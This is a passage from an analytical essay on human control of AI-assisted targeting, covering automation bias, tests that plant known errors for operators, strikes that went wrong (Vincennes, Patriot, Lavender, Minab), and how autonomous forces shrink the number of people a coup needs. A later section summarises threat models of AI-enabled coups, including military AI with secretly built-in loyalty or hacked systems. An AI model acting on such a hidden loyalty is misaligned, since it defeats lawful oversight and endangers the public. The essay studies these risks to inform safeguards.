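Most of the volunteers had also used the machine for only a few minutes, whereas an operator in a targeting cell may have seen a system be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut a system's mistakes from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 recommendations, and operators who used to refuse half of the wrong ones now refuse one in twenty. Wrong approvals fall from 50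 to 19. The better software saves lives, but the operators now stop only one of its mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations, down from 50.

The tasks differ from real targeting as well. Holbrook et al. warn that their task does not resemble military procedure, and their volunteers couldn't open a second source or ask a colleague. None of these studies tested serving officers approving realistic strikes, and the evidence on language models comes from medicine. An assessor therefore can't apply any of these percentages to a weapon and has to test the weapon's operators.

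### Why the approval rate says little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator approves 855 of the 900 correct ones (95 percent) and 80 of the 100 wrong ones (80 percent). That makes 935 approvals and 65 refusals.

Of the operator's 65 refusals, only 20 stopped a mistake, and the other 45 blocked correct recommendations. The error rate fell from 10 percent of all recommendations before review to 8.6 percent of those the operator approved. An official might still cite the 65 refusals as evidence that the operator has real control.

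Very different operators could produce the same approval rate.

| Operator | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Share of wrong targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in the example | 855 | 80 | 935 | 20% |
| Someone who refuses at random | About 842 | About 93 | 935 | About 7% |
| Someone who refuses only wrong targets | 900 | 35 | 935 | 65% |

Airport security researchers avoid this problem by counting four outcomes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts a screener's decisions by whether the bag held a threat and whether the screener reported one. The equivalent for strikes would mean counting approvals and refusals separately for right and wrong targets. The share of wrong targets refused measures how often the operator catches mistakes, and the share of right targets refused measures how often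 the operator refuses by mistake. Both are necessary, since an operator who refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

A force can't get these numbers from live operations because it doesn't know which 100 recommendations were wrong. It rarely learns whether a refused target was genuine, and a strike on the wrong building can look like a success from the air. The assessor therefore has to plant recommendations already known to be wrong.

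### Planting errors

Many countries already require airports to do this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot an inserted image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

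A missed test item must never lead to a real strike, so the test is safest in an exercise or on recorded data, with no weapon connected. The recordings should come from cases where investigators have established what the target was. Some test items should contain an error visible in the picture, such as a bus labelled as a launcher. Others should contain an error that the operator can find only by opening a second source or noticing that the picture is two years old. A few should show genuine military targets with too many civilians nearby. Testers should score each type separately, because an operator who catches every mislabelled bus may still never check a date.

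The planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that unrealistic images could make the airport system less effective. If a planted launcher has odd shadows, the test measures how well operators notice those shadows instead of how well they recognize launchers.

The result also depends on how often errors appear, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare (the low-prevalence effect). If one recommendation in ten is wrong in the test but operators normally see one in a hundred, the test will overstate how well they catch errors. But planting 100 errors at the normal rate takes 10,000 recommendations, so the test may have to run for weeks.

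A short test is also imprecise. If an operator refuses 16 of 20 planted errors, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. With 80 refusals out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. An operator who refuses all 20 could still be missing about one in seven over the long run. These ranges would be wider if the decisions were not independent, for example because the operator was tired or the same error was repeated.

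The test should run at the pace of the unit's busiest day, when each operator may have only seconds per decision. Operators should see what they see at work, with no hint about which files to open. They should also judge a similar set of cases without the machine's recommendation. If they accept 30 of 100 wrong targets on their own and 80 with the recommendation, the recommendation accounts for 50 of the mistakes, and poor pictures or poor training account for the other 30.

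The test must also make refusing as hard as it is in real operations. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation and a call to a superior, the test must include both. An exercise can't reproduce the damage refusing can do to a career, so the assessor should also find people who have refused real strikes and ask what happened to them. If nobody can name anyone who has refused, either the recommendations were excellent or operators don't feel free to refuse.

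The software should log when each recommendation appeared, which sources the operator opened, how long the decision took and what happened next. The log needs the outcome because a second officer might approve a refused target a minute later, in which case the first operator's refusal changed nothing. Where an attack proceeds unless the operator vetoes it, the log should also distinguish a deliberate decision to let it proceed from silence, which may mean that the operator never saw the recommendation.

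The force should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. If its operators refuse only a fifth of the planted errors, commanders should judge the weapon almost as if nobody were checking it.

### What helps

Training seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, and experienced radiologists did better than beginners, but neither study randomly assigned people to training. A short introduction might backfire, because switching in Horowitz and Kahn's study peaked among people who knew a little about AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. A planted-error test would be a good standard because it measures what people do as well as what they know.

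The evidence that displaying uncertainty helps is mixed. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labelled "extensively" tested and in 4.6 percent when it was labelled as still in testing, so they paid attention to the label. The comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. Such a label describes a whole system, but an operator needs to know how doubtful this particular target is. A general warning may do little, as the results with Holbrook's robot suggest. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the original picture beside the label would probably help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

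Several researchers recommend that people decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest it as a remedy for their own results, citing a study of people planning healthy meals. Yet their volunteers had already given a first answer before the robot disagreed, as had the doctors before they saw the language model's answer, and many still gave way. Deciding first may have made them more resistant, but it clearly isn't enough by itself. It also takes time, which a cell working at 18 seconds per target doesn't have. Its most dependable benefit is that the log then records every case in which the machine changed someone's mind.

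Designers can also withhold the recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which a computer's advice helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. The study concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and let the pilot decide. A targeting screen built this way would show the vehicle, the age of the picture and the people nearby, without labeling the vehicle a "launcher". This slows the decision somewhat, so it suits a parked truck better than an incoming missile.

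Regular work without the machine could slow the loss of skill and would show whether operators can still recognise a target by themselves. Continuing to plant errors after the test may also help, since operators who expect an error on any shift have a reason to keep looking.

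## Reviewing strikes and engagements that went wrong

Records of real attacks show how people behave under conditions that an exercise can't reproduce, such as fear for their lives or a commander's demand for speed. The evidence is strongest for the two oldest cases below, because the armed forces involved published their findings, and much weaker for the cases that involve modern AI.

### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

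On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar, tracking and missile control. It detected the airliner soon after take-off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, and tracked it correctly. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the system's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and broadcasting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and gaining speed. One had also picked up a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the airfield, where an Iranian military aircraft was on the ground. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner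 couldn't receive.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. He knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate *Stark* a year earlier, killing 37 sailors, after its crew failed to defend it. The ship's computer system had the correct altitude, but Rogers didn't get it. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays and report it aloud. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" played a major role.

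David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that he had seen the aircraft climbing and judged it harmless. He didn't challenge the cruiser before it fired.

This is an unusually good source because investigators could compare the crew's accounts with the machine's records. But the Navy was investigating itself, and the published report omitted that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged this in 1992.

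### Patriot batteries and friendly jets

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can fire at aircraft and missiles automatically or on a person's order. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery requested identification electronically but got no reply from the jet.

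According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from information about the wider air war. If the crew had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

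On 2 April another Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Paul Scharre describes the engagement in *Army of None* (2018). The unit's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

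The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that air-defence units couldn't combine their information well, and that Patriot's operating rules relied too heavily on automation. It wanted operators to have more control. The board counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, all successful, in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. Of the eleven objects Patriot shot down, nine were missiles and two were friendly jets.

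John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, examined the cases for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what its crews were still supposed to do. The crews had become monitors, but they trained mostly through routine drills that didn't teach them when the system was likely to be wrong. Testing had already revealed problems with how the software classified targets. Hawley doubted that putting a person back in charge of each shot would help much if that person lacked the skill to question the system.

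### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, software that Israeli forces reportedly used to find people to kill in Gaza. The article, published in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". According to the article, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Other software then alerted the army when the suspect entered his family's home. The officers said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians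 in a strike on one junior militant.

The article also says that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrong. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 isn't an estimate of mistaken killings.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify each target independently. A week later, the *Guardian* reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that found new Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. He said the tool had been used in 2021 and that people made the decisions. The talk makes the denial hard to accept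 as it stands, but it doesn't show how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army confirmed that it had changed its rules but said it still followed the law. The report supports the officers' account of how many deaths commanders would accept, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second figure, which is one officer's estimate for one stage of the process and may not describe other units or later months.

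In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters were about one in six of the dead. The army called the figures incorrect. The figures cover every kind of attack and leave out fighters the army couldn't name, so they can't show how often Lavender was wrong.

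If the account of 20-second checks is right, the haste was largely a choice. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in less than five 40-hour weeks. A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile immediately, but a suspect sleeping at home seldom poses that kind of threat.

### The school in Minab

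On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

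Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided munitions, and the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school was the intended point of impact. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission reached the same finding about a strike in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

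*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not find that Americans knew they were attacking a school. In other words, the attackers aimed at the building without doing enough to find out what it was. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

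American investigators suspected their own forces almost from the start, as Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By June the United States had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the inquiry's findings until after the November elections.

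The most detailed account of those findings comes from people involved in the review who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said and helps to separate four possible causes.

Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, so the error predated any recommendation from Maven. The New York Times (2026) suggests that nobody had corrected it because Iran's navy had long been a lower priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Analysts had about ten years after the wall went up to notice the change.

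The AI system Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's sources say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Someone who spent hours on the list might have noticed the school, but this is a guess. American analysts made a similar mistake without AI before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in 1999.

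Civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the site, and Bloomberg links this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Air Force Times cites Politico's report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one. He also cut about 90 percent of the staff at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the wider programme, which the administration ended in 2025, called for up-to-date maps of where civilians were. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm. The planners needed a map showing a school beside the base, though even a full team could have missed one site among more than a thousand.

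**Human approval.** Bloomberg describes Maven as informing a human decision, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final call, but nobody has published who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they had. The earlier decision about whether to re-check old intelligence may matter more. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software carried alerts to do so, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

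If CNN's sources are right, part of the software worked as a safeguard and people overrode it. That fits Bloomberg's account, since staff can ignore an alert about a record's age and still trust the list built from that record. The best explanation is that old intelligence made the school a target and the skipped checks left it on the list. Maven probably made the checks easier to skip by producing a finished-looking list so fast. Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI in it.

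Re-checking the targets would have taken little time compared with the months or years planners had spent on them. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a stored site with a recent image, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one working week.

Reports of the death toll differ, partly because some count only children and some include teachers or other adults.

| Who gives the figure | Deaths reported | Reported by |
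|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 boys and girls | EconoTimes |
| Airwars, updated in October 2026 | At least 157 at the school and a pharmacy next door, with at least 95 wounded | Airwars |
| A separate UN communication in July | At least 168, from information it had received | EconoTimes |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers | The New Arab |
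| Iranian government in March | More than 175 children and teachers | Reuters |

State media's two versions may come from a single count, if someone mistook a total of 168 for the number of children. The safest minimum is 157, because a UN inquiry and an independent monitor both give that figure.

### Somalia after Maven arrived

Minab was a single strike, but Namir Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examines how civilian harm changed across a whole campaign. Katrina Manson found that US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017, and the study compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

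| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about two-thirds of the additional deaths and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the rest.

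The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. The reported shares correspond to about 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear about one time in four.

Looser rules are a strong rival explanation for both the extra strikes and the extra deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Maven could also have led to more strikes by finding more targets, but Lawfare reports that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. If they left it disconnected for long, it can't have had much effect.

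Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across many cases. The headline on The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. The study does support the weaker conclusion that these records give no sign of Maven making strikes safer, which its advocates have claimed it would do.

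US Africa Command's own figures are far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, which The Intercept later published, concluded that the attackers had followed standard procedures and found no fault in how the command chooses targets.

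Checking has since become harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

One strike in Syria shows AI's role more clearly than the Somali totals do. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is right, Maven directed people's attention to the vehicle, and a person then decided what it meant. It is not known how long the commander took to decide.

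Even the military may not be able to say what AI did in a strike. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the dead included Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars reports that a Central Command official said Maven had helped to identify the targets. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the attacks.

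### Would approval, a veto or another reviewer have helped?

The table compares the cases with enough evidence for a judgement. The last two columns are estimates of what would have happened, so they are less certain than the rest.

| Case | Who or what decided to fire | Would a veto have helped? | Would another reviewer have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | The captain, in under four minutes | Probably not, since he believed the threat was real | Yes, if the reviewer read the altitude directly |
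| Patriot and the Tornado | The crew, in about a minute | Probably not | Yes, with a link to the wider air picture |
| Patriot and the Hornet | The software, once the launchers were ready | Only if the crew knew it was about to fire | Perhaps, by noticing the automatic mode |
| Lavender | An officer, in about 20 seconds by one account | Probably not | Yes, with time to examine the evidence behind the score |
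| Minab | A person, after an unknown time | Only if new information arrived before impact | Yes, with a recent image of the site |

Requiring human approval would have been a change only in the Hornet case, where it probably would have saved the pilot because nobody had yet decided to fire. In the other four cases, people already approved the attack.

A veto would have added little in those cases, because someone who approves an attack on false information has no reason to cancel it a minute later. Newer Tomahawk missiles can accept orders in flight, so someone might have been able to call off the Minab strike after launch, but only after finding out about the school.

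More reviewers help only if they can see the error. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the errors visible in the evidence they examine. If the reviewers use separate evidence and every error is visible to each of them, one catches 50 percent, two catch 75 percent and three catch about 88 percent. Now suppose they all read the same file, and 60 percent of the errors don't show up in it. One reviewer then catches 20 percent, two catch 30 percent and three catch 35 percent. Adding more reviewers can never raise the total above 40 percent. A tenth officer reading "IRGC facility" in the same database would have been about as unlikely to catch the error as the second.

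Extra time may not correct a mistaken belief either. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours, and an Air Force investigation found that they had interpreted what they saw to fit their belief that he was planning an attack. The investigation recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging such beliefs. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses this strike alongside the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 people. Neither attack relied on modern targeting AI, so an assessor shouldn't treat the human process that AI replaces as a safe baseline.

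An assessor also should not treat a system's high confidence score as a second opinion that settles a doubtful case, because the score adds no new evidence. According to Air Force Times, an Air Force targeting program was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data.

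### Refusals that nobody records

These cases make human approval look worse than it is, because they include only attacks that went ahead. When an officer rejects a bad target, nobody is killed, so no inquiry opens. If one targeting cell rejects forty wrong targets and mistakenly strikes four, and another rejects none and also strikes four, an outsider sees four mistaken strikes from each.

The bias also affects judgements about machines. The public seldom hears about strikes that software correctly warned against, or schools that an alert kept off a target list. The alerts that CNN's sources described may have saved other buildings before the Minab strike, when people ignored the alerts.

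Civil aviation has a partial remedy in the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which American pilots and controllers report near misses, including their own mistakes, so investigators can learn from flights that landed safely. A military version would record attacks that someone stopped, why they stopped them and what the target turned out to be. Carlson's view of Flight 655 would have belonged in that record even if Rogers had listened to him and the airliner had landed in Dubai.

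## Counting the people whose cooperation is needed

Suppose a president wants to clear a square full of protesters with a hundred armed drones that wait for approval before each shot. If one loyal officer gives all the approvals, a human is in the loop for every shot, but the president has to persuade only that officer. With a hundred soldiers carrying rifles, the president would have to persuade most of them.

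Two numbers describe this difference. The cooperation count is the smallest number of people whose cooperation is enough to use the force, and the refusal count is the smallest number whose refusal is enough to stop it. The table gives both for a weapon with five launch officers.

| Rule for launching | Cooperation count | Refusal count |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer can launch | 1 | 5 |
| Any two together can launch | 2 | 4 |
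| Any three together can launch | 3 | 3 |
| All five must agree | 5 | 1 |

If any k of n people can launch, the cooperation count is k and the refusal count is n − k + 1. Misuse is hardest when the cooperation count is high and the refusal count is low. The same arrangement makes lawful defence fragile, because if all n must agree, one sick or dead officer can keep the weapon from firing.

Counting the people needed is harder for a real force than for launch officers. The assessor has to name the task first, because firing one drone, seizing a capital overnight and holding a country for a year take very different numbers of people. If a commander can replace an operator in ten minutes, that operator's refusal delays an attack by only ten minutes, so the refusal count should include enough people to exhaust the replacements. It should leave out the person who wants the attack. If the president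 in the example controls the drones personally, the cooperation count is 1 and nobody else's refusal can stop the drones.

### Why rulers have needed many people

The idea that this need for people restrains rulers is much older than military AI. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which comes from people acting together and so depends on numbers, from violence, which depends on implements. Governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, but she thought further improvements hardly changed a revolution's chances, which depended on whether soldiers and police kept obeying. Once they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

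Her other example is Charles de Gaulle, the French president, who left Paris during the unrest of 1968 to see General Massu. Arendt argued that he went to win the army's support with concessions, and that he could have stayed in Paris if commands had been enough.

She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might permit "one man with a pushbutton at his disposal to destroy whomever he pleases". Until such soldiers exist, she wrote, even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers.

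Hungary also shows a weakness in the argument, because a government whose own soldiers refuse orders may be able to rely on foreign troops. Soviet troops crushed the revolution that November.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Because these weapons need so few operators, he thinks they could also let a democratic government get around the laws and customs that keep its army from turning on the population.

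Amodei has in mind swarms of millions or billions of fully autonomous drones controlled by very powerful AI, but his worry about how few people would need to cooperate also applies when a human approves every shot, as the loyal officer in the square does.

The most detailed version is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup therefore has to win over people who would probably refuse. If machines replaced those people, the plotter would no longer need to win them over.

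They describe four ways this could happen. Engineers could build military AI that puts one leader's orders above the law, perhaps because nobody decided which should take precedence when the two conflict. A developer could secretly build in loyalty to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker could hack many systems at once. Or a company or official with exclusive access to advanced AI could secretly build a new force. The first three require armed forces to have deployed autonomous systems widely, and all four assume AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025.

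These paths complicate the two counts, because an organisation chart doesn't list a hacker or an engineer who has hidden a loyalty in the software. An assessor should count everyone who could in practice make the weapons fire or stop them, including people with no legal authority to do either.

### Ten operators and a five percent chance

Splitting control of a force among ten operators lowers the chance that an unlawful order is fully obeyed, but that chance can remain high. Suppose a commander orders an unlawful attack on a crowd and each operator has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. If one operator controls the whole force, the chance of full obedience is 95 percent. If ten operators each control a tenth, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

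Yet on average, 95 percent of the force attacks the crowd either way. With one operator, the whole force attacks 95 percent of the time and none of it attacks otherwise. With ten, an average of nine and a half operators fire. If the ten decide independently, the chance that they all refuse and the attack stops completely is about one in ten trillion.

Extra operators help guard against a plot if it would fail without nearly all of them. Suppose plotters want to seal off a parliament by blocking the ten roads to it, using a different operator's drones on each road.

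| Roads the plotters must block | Chance that enough of the ten operators obey |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 60% |
| At least 9 | 91% |
| At least 8 | 99% |

A single operator in charge of all ten roads would obey 95 percent of the time. Splitting the force among ten people therefore protects the parliament well if one open road would ruin the plan, but it makes the plotters slightly more likely to succeed if they need to block only eight.

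Extra operators also help if refusals spread, for example, if the first refusal gives each operator who would otherwise have obeyed a 50 percent chance of refusing too.

| Number of operators | Expected share of force used, independent refusals | Expected share of force used, spreading refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 | 95% | 48% |

A larger group is a better safeguard because it is more likely to include someone who will be the first to refuse. A group of a hundred operators almost certainly includes such a person.

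The 50 percent is invented, but there is experimental evidence that refusal can spread. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In a standard version of the experiment, 26 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. When two of Milgram's assistants posed as fellow volunteers and refused partway through, only 4 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. Soldiers who face punishment might follow a refuser less readily than these civilians in a laboratory did. Obedience can also spread, since someone who sees nine colleagues fire may be ashamed to hold back.

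Refusal can spread only if people know about it. Soldiers standing in a line can see a man lower his rifle, but a drone operator in a separate room may never hear that a colleague refused. If the software automatically passes the refuser's drones to the next operator, the refusal changes nothing and nobody else learns of it.

The example also assumes that operators are a random sample, whereas a ruler would choose them. Suppose that one soldier in twenty would obey any order. An army of 100,000 has 5,000 of them, which is too few to do the work of the whole army but five times as many as a drone force with 1,000 operators needs. Being able to select operators this way may be the most serious effect of smaller crews, because it removes the 5 percent chance of refusal that the calculation began with.

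### Soldiers who refused

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against pro-democracy protesters. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. Other officers led his troops to Beijing. Crowds blocked the first columns, which withdrew, but on the night of 3 June soldiers from several parts of China, including those of the 38th, shot their way into the city. By the lowest credible estimates, they killed hundreds of people.

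Xu commanded one of the most important formations near the capital, but his refusal wasn't enough to stop the crackdown. China's leaders had many other units and about two weeks to bring them in. Although the 38th formally needed its commander's cooperation, in practice another general could take his place.

In Moscow two years later, refusals within the security forces helped defeat a coup. On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into the city. They needed to capture the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition with a large crowd outside. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, didn't want to storm it. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and the head of the air force opposed the coup. The coup collapsed on the third day, after three civilians had died.

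Accounts conflict over whether Alpha disobeyed a final order or the plotters never gave one. If the plotters held back because they doubted their troops would obey, the possibility of refusal protected the parliament without anyone having to refuse. But they were also indecisive, and nobody knows how a more ruthless group would have fared with the same soldiers.

Refusal may have spread fastest in French Algeria in April 1961, when four retired generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. De Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating. The generals couldn't run the army without them, and the revolt collapsed within days.

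Research on coups partly supports the argument from mass cooperation. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Most of these needed active help from far less than a whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains why those other forces often stand aside. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join the side they expect everyone else to join. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations to make their victory look certain.

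Coups have often needed the active help of a few hundred or a few thousand people, and the inaction of many more. An autonomous force could reduce the number of active helpers to a handful. It could also make the inaction of others less important, if the force were strong enough to defeat soldiers who resisted.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Defections probably helped those campaigns win, but soldiers also desert governments that are already losing, so the figure can't show how many campaigns would have failed without them. About half succeeded without such defections, perhaps because strikes and boycotts cost the government too much.

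### Objections to relying on refusal

**People obey criminal orders too.** In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German police battalion in occupied Poland, told his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of the battalion's nearly 500 men stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed around 1,500 people that day. This is close to the example with independent refusals, in which a few people decline and the rest carry out the order.

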